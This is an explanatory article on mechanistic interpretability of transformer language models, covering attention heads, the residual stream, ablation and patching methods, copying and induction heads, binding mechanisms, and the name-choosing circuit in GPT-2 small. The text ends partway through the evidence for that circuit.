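# Recurring building blocks in transformer circuits: copying heads, inhibition heads and threshold neurons

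## What does it mean to say that a language model is built from primitives?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure by studying the parts of the trained network. They have found small parts whose function can be described in a phrase, such as "copy the word at the position this part attends to". Such a part counts as a primitive if it also contributes to more than one behaviour. Some researchers suggest that a fairly small set of primitives, combined in different ways, explains much of what language models do. Judging that suggestion requires some knowledge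 of how a transformer works and how researchers show that a part matters. The suggestion also combines several claims, each of which could be true or false separately.

### Inside a transformer

The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which much of this research began, passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

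*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the running vector at each position as a residual stream. A component, meaning an attention head or a whole MLP block, takes its input from the stream (called reading) and adds its output back to it (called writing). At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added. Heads within a layer work independently, and their outputs sum. A head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9, because its output stays in the stream unless something in between cancels it. Researchers can therefore draw a model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input.

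An attention head has two separable halves. Its QK matrix compares the stream at the current position with the stream at every position so far, and softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights that sum to one. Its OV matrix transforms whatever the head picks up. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, trimmed a little, the output at position *i* is

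$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position *j* and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from *i* to *j*. If a head puts weight 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it adds nine parts of Mary's transformed vector and one part of John's. QK settles where the head looks and OV settles what it writes, so two heads can attend to the same word with opposite results: one raises the word's logit and the other lowers it.

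Each neuron *u* in an MLP block takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own input vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function. This gives the neuron's activation $n_u$, which scales a fixed output vector $w_u$. The block's output is the sum $\sum_u n_u w_u$ over all its neurons. Multiplying $w_u$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits the neuron raises or lowers when it is active.

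Each component's direct share of a logit is easy to compute because the components' outputs are added together. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, as it labelled sentences by following examples in its prompt. The shares summed to the model's margin between two labels with a mean error of 0.045 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). But this method credits only the last component to write. Heads in the final six layers wrote most of the answer, while the earlier heads that had fetched it wrote little of it themselves. Finding out what an answer depends on therefore requires intervening on the model.

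### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The oldest way to look for one is ablation, which means overwriting a component's output and checking what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. It instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of similar sentences. This removes only the information that varies across the set. If every sentence in the set has a name in the same place, the average still indicates that a name belongs there, but not which one.

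Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with one from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". One runs the first prompt and stores its activations, runs the second for comparison, then runs the second again with a single stored activation pasted in. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method cannot detect what the prompts have in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that deal with the person, but will miss any that represent only that the answer is a country.

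The direction of patching also matters. Noising pastes activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks, while denoising pastes clean activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose component C responds if either A or B does, as in an OR gate. Noising only one of them changes nothing because the other suffices, so noising the model one component at a time misses both. Denoising finds both. If C needs A and B together, as in an AND gate, noising finds both and denoising misses them. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the AND gate, and a pair of redundant heads resembles the OR gate.

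Patching a component also changes everything downstream of it, which blurs direct and indirect effects. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one component sends to another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, set it out as four runs:

1. Run prompt A and store every activation.
2. Run prompt B and store every activation.
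3. Run B with the sender's output taken from A. Hold the later components at their stored B values, except the receiver, which recomputes.
4. Run B once more with only the receiver's new value inserted, and measure the change in the logits.

In practice both teams also let the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" connection here means one that does not pass through another attention head. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) turned the technique into a general test. The experimenter hypothesises which paths matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures what share of the behaviour remains.

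### When is a circuit good enough?

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria and used a toy example to show why one is not enough. In the example, a model *M* has two identical branches, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Each branch is a chain that fails if any link fails, and the model answers correctly if either branch works. The task score $F$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To score a circuit, we knock out everything outside it.

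Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The branch $C_1$ alone meets this criterion, since $F(M)$ and $F(C_1)$ are both 1, even though it omits half the mechanism.

A circuit $C$ is complete if it and the model $M$ perform similarly whenever the same components are removed from both. Formally, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of $C$. Suppose the circuit contains only $C_1$. If all of $C_1$ is removed, the circuit scores 0, but the model still scores 1 because it has $C_2$. This difference shows that the circuit is missing $C_2$. A circuit that includes both branches passes the test.

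Minimality keeps unnecessary parts out of a circuit. For every part *v*, there must be some set *K* of other parts in the circuit such that removing *v* changes the score substantially once *K* has been removed. In the two-branch circuit, removing any one link changes nothing while the other branch is intact, but lowers the score from 1 to 0 if that branch has already been removed. Every link therefore belongs in the circuit.

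These criteria are harder to apply to real models. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name in a sentence. Those heads have about 67 million subsets, so completeness can only be tested on a sample of them. The circuit kept 87% of the model's score, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal made the circuit's score differ from the model's by 3.09, compared with a full score of 3.56. Minimality is hard to apply because the word has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a toy network to distinguish four. Under one of them, a circuit is minimal if no single component can be removed, even if it contains two components that cancel each other out and could be removed together.

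The choice of substitute value can determine the result. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads at the position where the model answers and replaced the rest with averages over ordinary text. The margin for the right label fell from +1.13 nats to −0.79, but it fell just as far when they kept a random set of heads or none at all, so the test did not separate good circuits from bad ones. When they used averages over matched prompts instead, a slightly larger circuit preserved about 60% of the margin, and random sets preserved far less.

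Passing the tests also doesn't make a circuit unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits for one copying task from five models of the open Pythia family. The search deletes connections whose loss barely changes the output. They varied only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections, but a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Different circuit diagrams may therefore describe the same mechanism, which makes it harder to count shared parts by comparing diagrams.

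### Where the idea of shared parts came from

The proposal is older than most circuit work on language models. In *Zoom In*, a study of networks that classify images, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, such as a detector for curves; that weighted connections join features into circuits; and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the third claim universality. If its strongest form held, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" to catalogue across models. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in four image networks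 of different design.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers, starting with models of at most two layers and no MLP blocks, hoping to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger models. By 2023 researchers had described circuits for several individual tasks, but critics complained that each circuit explained only its own task. Merullo and colleagues responded by comparing the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, and found that they shared about 78% of their heads. They concluded that it may yet be possible to explain models through "a relatively small number of interpretable task-general algorithmic building blocks".

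They also described the most pessimistic case, in which the model handles each task with its own mechanism and a complete set of circuits would help researchers no more than the model itself. The concern is the length of the description. If a thousand tasks share forty kinds of component, researchers may only need to describe how those components connect in the next task, rather than starting from scratch as they would if the tasks shared nothing.

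### Four claims in one

The modest version of the claim is that a part of the model has a function we can describe. Where a head attends is weak evidence of its function, and correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is better evidence. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues went further by setting the weights by hand from their own description and checking that the result behaved like the original. Short descriptions are often incomplete. In the simplest account of induction heads, they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer model, where it scored 28.2% on a scale on which 0% means no better than assuming that these heads do not matter. Allowing for extra information that first-layer heads pass along raised the score to 48.6%.

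A stronger claim is that the part keeps its job on other inputs. The evidence for a circuit covers only the prompts used to find it, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a part that behaves one way on a narrow set of texts can behave very differently on another. Supporting the stronger claim therefore requires repeating the test on inputs that weren't used to identify the job. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured something close to this across five models and six tasks. They extracted a circuit for each example and calculated what share of its parts appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples of the same task. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for single neurons. This measures how consistently a component matters, but a component can matter on every example without doing the same thing each time.

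Reuse means that the same physical component contributes to several tasks within one model. Overlap between two tasks' circuits is evidence of reuse, but it is easy to overrate. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did (5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits). However, the components these circuits shared were mostly MLP blocks, and a block needed for every task could be a primitive or could do general processing that the model needs to work at all. To support the idea of building blocks, a shared component must do the same statable job in both tasks, and intervening on it in one task should have the effect we would predict from its role in the other task's circuit.

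Recurrence across models is the claim that separately trained models develop the same kind of component. It is independent of reuse, though the 2020 phrase "across models and tasks" covers both. A model could use every head for ten tasks and still resemble no other model. Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard of evidence for recurrence, which is to show that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same weights connect them. Gao and Gao, comparing three models, distinguish the features of a circuit that follow from the architecture. For example, attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve must still attend somewhere, and in any transformer some position will absorb that attention. Finding such a position in every model is therefore little evidence of what training tends to produce. The heads that suppress the most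 recently seen label are better evidence, because they appear in all three models and nothing in the architecture requires them.

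## How does an attention head copy, and how does it know what to copy?

Researchers understand copying better than anything else attention heads do. Whether a head copies depends on its OV matrix, and researchers can test for copying by multiplying three matrices. It is harder to explain how the head's QK matrix selects the token to copy, and researchers have revised their account of this more than once since 2021.

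### Copying in the weights

Suppose a head puts all its attention on one token. The token's vector, a row of the embedding matrix $W_E$, passes through the OV matrix and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Ferrando and colleagues call the product of the three the full OV circuit:

$$M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

The matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row *s* and column *t* is the change in the logit of *t* when the head attends fully to *s*. This ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers. In a copying head, the diagonal entries are mostly large and positive, so attending to a token usually raises that token's own logit.

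A vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the head have

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with rows and columns in that order, and suppose that each token has appeared once in the text. The QK comparison gives raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and divides by the total. The attention weights are therefore 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The head adds up the rows of $M$ in these proportions:

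$$\begin{aligned} \text{Mary:}\quad & 0.844 \times 4 - 0.114 \times 1 = 3.26 \\ \text{John:}\quad & -0.844 \times 1 + 0.114 \times 4 = -0.39 \\ \text{the:}\quad & 0.042 \times 1 = 0.04 \end{aligned}$$

If no other component contributed, softmax would turn these logits into probabilities of 93.8%, 2.4% and 3.8%. If the head split its attention evenly between the two names, it would add 1.5 to each name's logit, favouring neither. GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name ends in copying heads like this one, called name mover heads.

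For a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read directly, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that $M$ only scales, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue, so that $vM = \lambda v$. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to this combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. The toy matrix has eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1. The eigenvalue for "Mary minus John" is 5, so Mary's lead of 0.73 in attention becomes a lead of 3.65 in logits. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In a one-layer model without MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads had predominantly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with their inspection of the weights.

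The test can mislead, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal. Positive eigenvalues guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but individual tokens can be exceptions. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to its second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat the test as strong evidence rather than proof. They also describe heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such heads copy something, but not a token. In deeper layers there is a further difficulty: the stream at the attended position contains much more than the token's embedding, and $M$ ignores everything that earlier components have added.

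### From plausible copying to induction

In a one-layer model, the attention score depends only on the current token, the candidate source token, and their positions. The head can learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, and attend to any of these that have already appeared. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the name "Ralph", which is usually a single token that includes the space before it. At the start of a paragraph there is no space, so the name splits into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to the earlier whole-name token and raise the logit of "alph".

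Once a head attends to a source token, its effect on the output depends only on that token, which causes a particular kind of error. For example, a head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

A second layer allows a better method, the induction head. To copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, it must attend to a token because of the token *before* it, and a single head cannot compute that from the two tokens it compares. An earlier head has to supply the information. Take the sequence "tin owl red cup tin", where the model must predict the sixth token:

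1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends one step back and writes what it finds into the stream. The stream at "owl" now also records "tin", the stream at "red" records "owl", and so on.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "tin" computes a query, the vector that it compares with every earlier position, from the current token.
3. Each earlier position offers a key for the comparison, which the head computes from the record of the preceding token. The key at "owl" contains "tin", so it matches, and most of the attention goes there.
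4. The OV matrix reads the token "owl" itself at that position and raises its logit.

If "owl" comes next, the same steps predict "red". The method works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. When there is no match, the head attends to the first token of the text and has little effect.

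Elhage and colleagues call step 3 K-composition, because the induction head computes its keys from another head's output. They found these heads by looking for strong K-composition, so its presence is not independent evidence that the heads work this way. The matrix that compares keys and queries also had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as a "same token" test requires. This is separate evidence, because strong K-composition does not imply that the key and query match. Some of their two-layer models had more elaborate versions, in which an early head attends further back than one token, presumably so that later heads can match longer stretches of text.

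GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour in another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of an early head that attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves the position of that occurrence. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Two heads can therefore both count as induction heads even though their weights implement different algorithms.

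### A sudden change early in training

Analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They then proposed that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt without changing its weights. They measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a large difference means that extra context helps.

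They followed 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters through training. In models with more than one layer, the measure jumped from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. After the change, a model reading the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* predicted the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs, far better than before. It did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then.

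Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a trainable number for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This change gives every head the information that otherwise requires a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models showed the jump, which they normally never do, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The team also removed heads from small trained models and found that, in those without MLP blocks, almost all the measured in-context learning came from induction heads.

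Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. They had no ablations of their full-scale models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the induction test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word across English, French and German versions of a text. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers have to finish the translation. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category in an invented labelling task. The most serious alternative they raised was that other kinds of head that depend on earlier heads might form in the same window, and might matter more than induction heads in larger models.

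### Heads that carry the task

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, a narrower idea than a falling loss. In few-shot learning, a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:" leads the model to answer "dry". The answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so literal copying cannot produce it. A rival explanation for this ability relies on function vectors, which encode tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding a function vector to the residual stream makes the model do the task even without useful examples.

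Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random sequences. To find function-vector heads, they averaged a head's output over good prompts for a task *t*, giving $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and pasted the average in:

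$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is what the model assigns to the right answer *y*. A high score means that the head's output alone goes some way towards restoring the task.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no members in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This correlation could have misled earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than it did after random removals. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced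 accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

These results are compatible with much of what Olsson and colleagues measured. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference between early and late loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects became closer as model size increased. Induction heads help with the repetition common in ordinary text, while function-vector heads help with few-shot tasks. Neither controlled ablation removes the heads that rank at the top on both scores, so the experiment does not measure how much those heads' induction behaviour contributes.

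### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The translating head in the 13-billion-parameter model suggests another distinction, between heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words. Translation cannot proceed token by token, because a word may have four tokens in one language and two in the other. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. They gave a model a random sequence that contained a multi-token word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing") and then repeated the sequence as far as "w". They took one head's output at the position just before "w" and pasted it into a run whose first half they had scrambled. If the probability of "ax" rose, the head had carried information about more than the next token, "w". They identified ordinary token induction heads with a similar test that used random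 tokens and measured the effect one step earlier.

The two scores picked out largely different heads in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word.

Ablation showed that concept heads and token heads have different functions. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense but not to translate. The model could still copy a list of English words after either removal, since either kind of head can do this. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a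 list comprehension, a more compact form of the same code.

Feucht and colleagues also found that concept heads transmit a word's meaning. They took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and pasted them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Function-vector heads instead transmit what to do with the word. When the team moved these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English.

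Some heads fit more than one category. One of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words, and in both Llama models the top concept head is also the top function-vector head. Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, and the two routes were less separate for single-token words.

### Training with less reason to copy

A model might need induction heads to learn, even if they contribute little to few-shot tasks once it is trained. Yin and Steinhardt found signs of this in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, and none moved in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction helps models develop function-vector heads, and noted that interfering with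 induction during training could test this.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did so with a method called HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Normally every token in the training text contributes to the loss that training reduces. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already appeared together in the same context window, because an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. The text stayed the same, so the model still processed the repetitions, but predicting them did not lower the loss.

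The intervention reduced copying but did not eliminate it. The one-billion-parameter HAPAX model ended training with 66% lower accuracy on repeated random sequences than a normal model. The drop was due to which tokens were excluded, because a control run that excluded the same number at random performed almost normally. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for HAPAX. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, while Sahin and colleagues found only one such head in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten best prefix-matching heads that remained lowered the logit of the token to be copied, so attention in the induction pattern is poor evidence that a head copies.

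Few-shot learning survived in the HAPAX model, which averaged 19.5% across 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Part of the normal model's score came from answers that appeared among the examples in the prompt. With examples chosen to exclude the right answer, the normal model fell to 15.1%, while HAPAX scored 22.1%. The effect was clearest on three tasks with whole sentences as input, where the normal model's average dropped from 39.2% to 4.7% and HAPAX's rose from 9.4% to 18.1%. Both models acquired few-shot ability at about the same point in training, and function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model.

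This is evidence against the idea that few-shot learning can develop only after many induction heads suddenly form. But HAPAX did not eliminate prefix matching, so a weaker precursor could still help few-shot learning develop. The main comparison also uses only one training run per condition, and its models get most of the answers wrong, though a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The experiment does clarify the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw, which mainly reflected models learning to repeat text. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the loss difference using only tokens that induction could not predict, the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared.

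### Choosing a source by reference

An induction head needs a repeated token to match, but many questions about a text require the model to connect two words, which researchers call binding. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model has to connect "Ann" with "pie" and retrieve the name later.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found a recurring pattern they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the position that will need the payload. Attention matches pointer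 to address through the QK matrix, and the OV matrix brings the payload forward.

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is about Carla and the cup. In the account Prakash and colleagues propose, the model tags each character, object and drink as first or second of its kind. It copies the tags of Carla and the cup to "coffee", where they form an address, and later to the final token, where they form a pointer. Matching the pointer to the address retrieves only the drink's tag, "second". That tag then serves as the pointer in another lookback, which retrieves the word "coffee".

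To test this, the team used a second story with new drinks and the order of the characters and objects reversed, so that the right answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned. They copied the residual stream at the final token of this story into the original run. When they did this at layers after 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already fetched the word. At layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is what a pointer meaning "the first drink" would select in the original one. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. Because the team patched the residual stream, the experiment locates the pointer by layer and position but does not identify the heads that use it.

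Prakash and colleagues consider lookbacks fundamentally different from induction. In induction, the model copies the earlier token only to the next position. It doesn't need to copy anything to the later occurrence, because the matching token is already there.

With two characters, "first" and "second" are enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried lists of up to 20 bound groups and found that position alone no longer identified the source. They distinguished three signals by patching the final token's stream between two prompts:

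- The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- The other is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The answer to the second prompt is "pie", which is in the second group. If the patched stream carries a position, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the original list. If it carries the name in the question (a lexical signal), the model should look up Ann in the original list and answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to the answer token (a reflexive signal), the model should answer "pie".

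In Gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others fell on neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals compensated, depending on where the answer stood within its group. Attention only runs backwards, so in "Tim loves tea" the model can store "Tim" at "tea" but not the reverse. The lexical signal therefore works for "What does Tim love?", whereas "Who loves tea?" requires a reflexive pointer. The "pie" result could also mean that the model had already retrieved the answer, so the team repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that was absent from the original prompt. The model did not output "cod" at the layer in question, as expected if the signal there was a pointer without a target, but it did one layer later.

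Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula for the score of each group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ identify the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also supports neighbouring groups, and its width σ changes along the list. The other two terms each support a single group. The weights *w* and the width come from fitting the formula to the model's answers after patching.

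The predicted probabilities matched the model's with a score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ). Position alone, treated as a single exact choice, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 for guessing all groups equally. Treating position as exact but keeping the other two signals scored 0.85. The 0.95 score is for Gemma-2-2b-it on one task, about music; Qwen2.5-7b-it and other tasks showed similar trends. The patching experiments covered nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks.

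The balance between the signals also shifts with the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups. The pattern held at first, but as the filler grew, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied more on position, which had also become less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

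## How does a model stop itself from copying the wrong word?

A copying head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, so copying alone cannot pick the right word when a text offers two candidates. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model could copy either name, but only "Mary" makes sense. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with a single attention head ruled out names that were not in the sentence, but it attended about equally to the two that were and gave each a probability of about 0.5.

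Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small makes this choice. In their task, called indirect object identification, a sentence mentions the giver twice and the recipient once, and the model must name the recipient. They built the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the recipient had a higher logit than the giver 99.3% of the time, and its average lead was 3.56. A lead of that size makes the recipient about 35 times as probable as the giver.

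A model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The circuit in GPT-2 small does something close to this.

### One sentence from start to finish

Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. In the sentence about Mary and John, the heads work in this order:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write information about its position into the stream.
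2. Induction heads provide the same information by another route. They attend from the second "John" to "went", where a previous-token head has recorded the first "John". In other texts they would promote "went" as the next word, but here later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John".
3. At the final word, "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John", pick up this information and write it into the stream at "to".
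4. Name mover heads compute their queries from the stream at "to". Because of what the inhibition heads wrote there, the queries favour "Mary" over "John".
5. The OV matrices of the name movers copy "Mary", which raises its logit.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
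| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

The backup heads matter mostly when an experimenter removes the name movers. The negative name movers are odder because they lower the logit of the correct answer.

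### The evidence for the circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They took the replacement values from sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so the replacement removes the information the task requires.

Patching the direct path from each head to the logits showed that losing the three name movers reduced the recipient's lead most. On average, 59% of their attention went to the recipient. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was for more than 95% of the samples with all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

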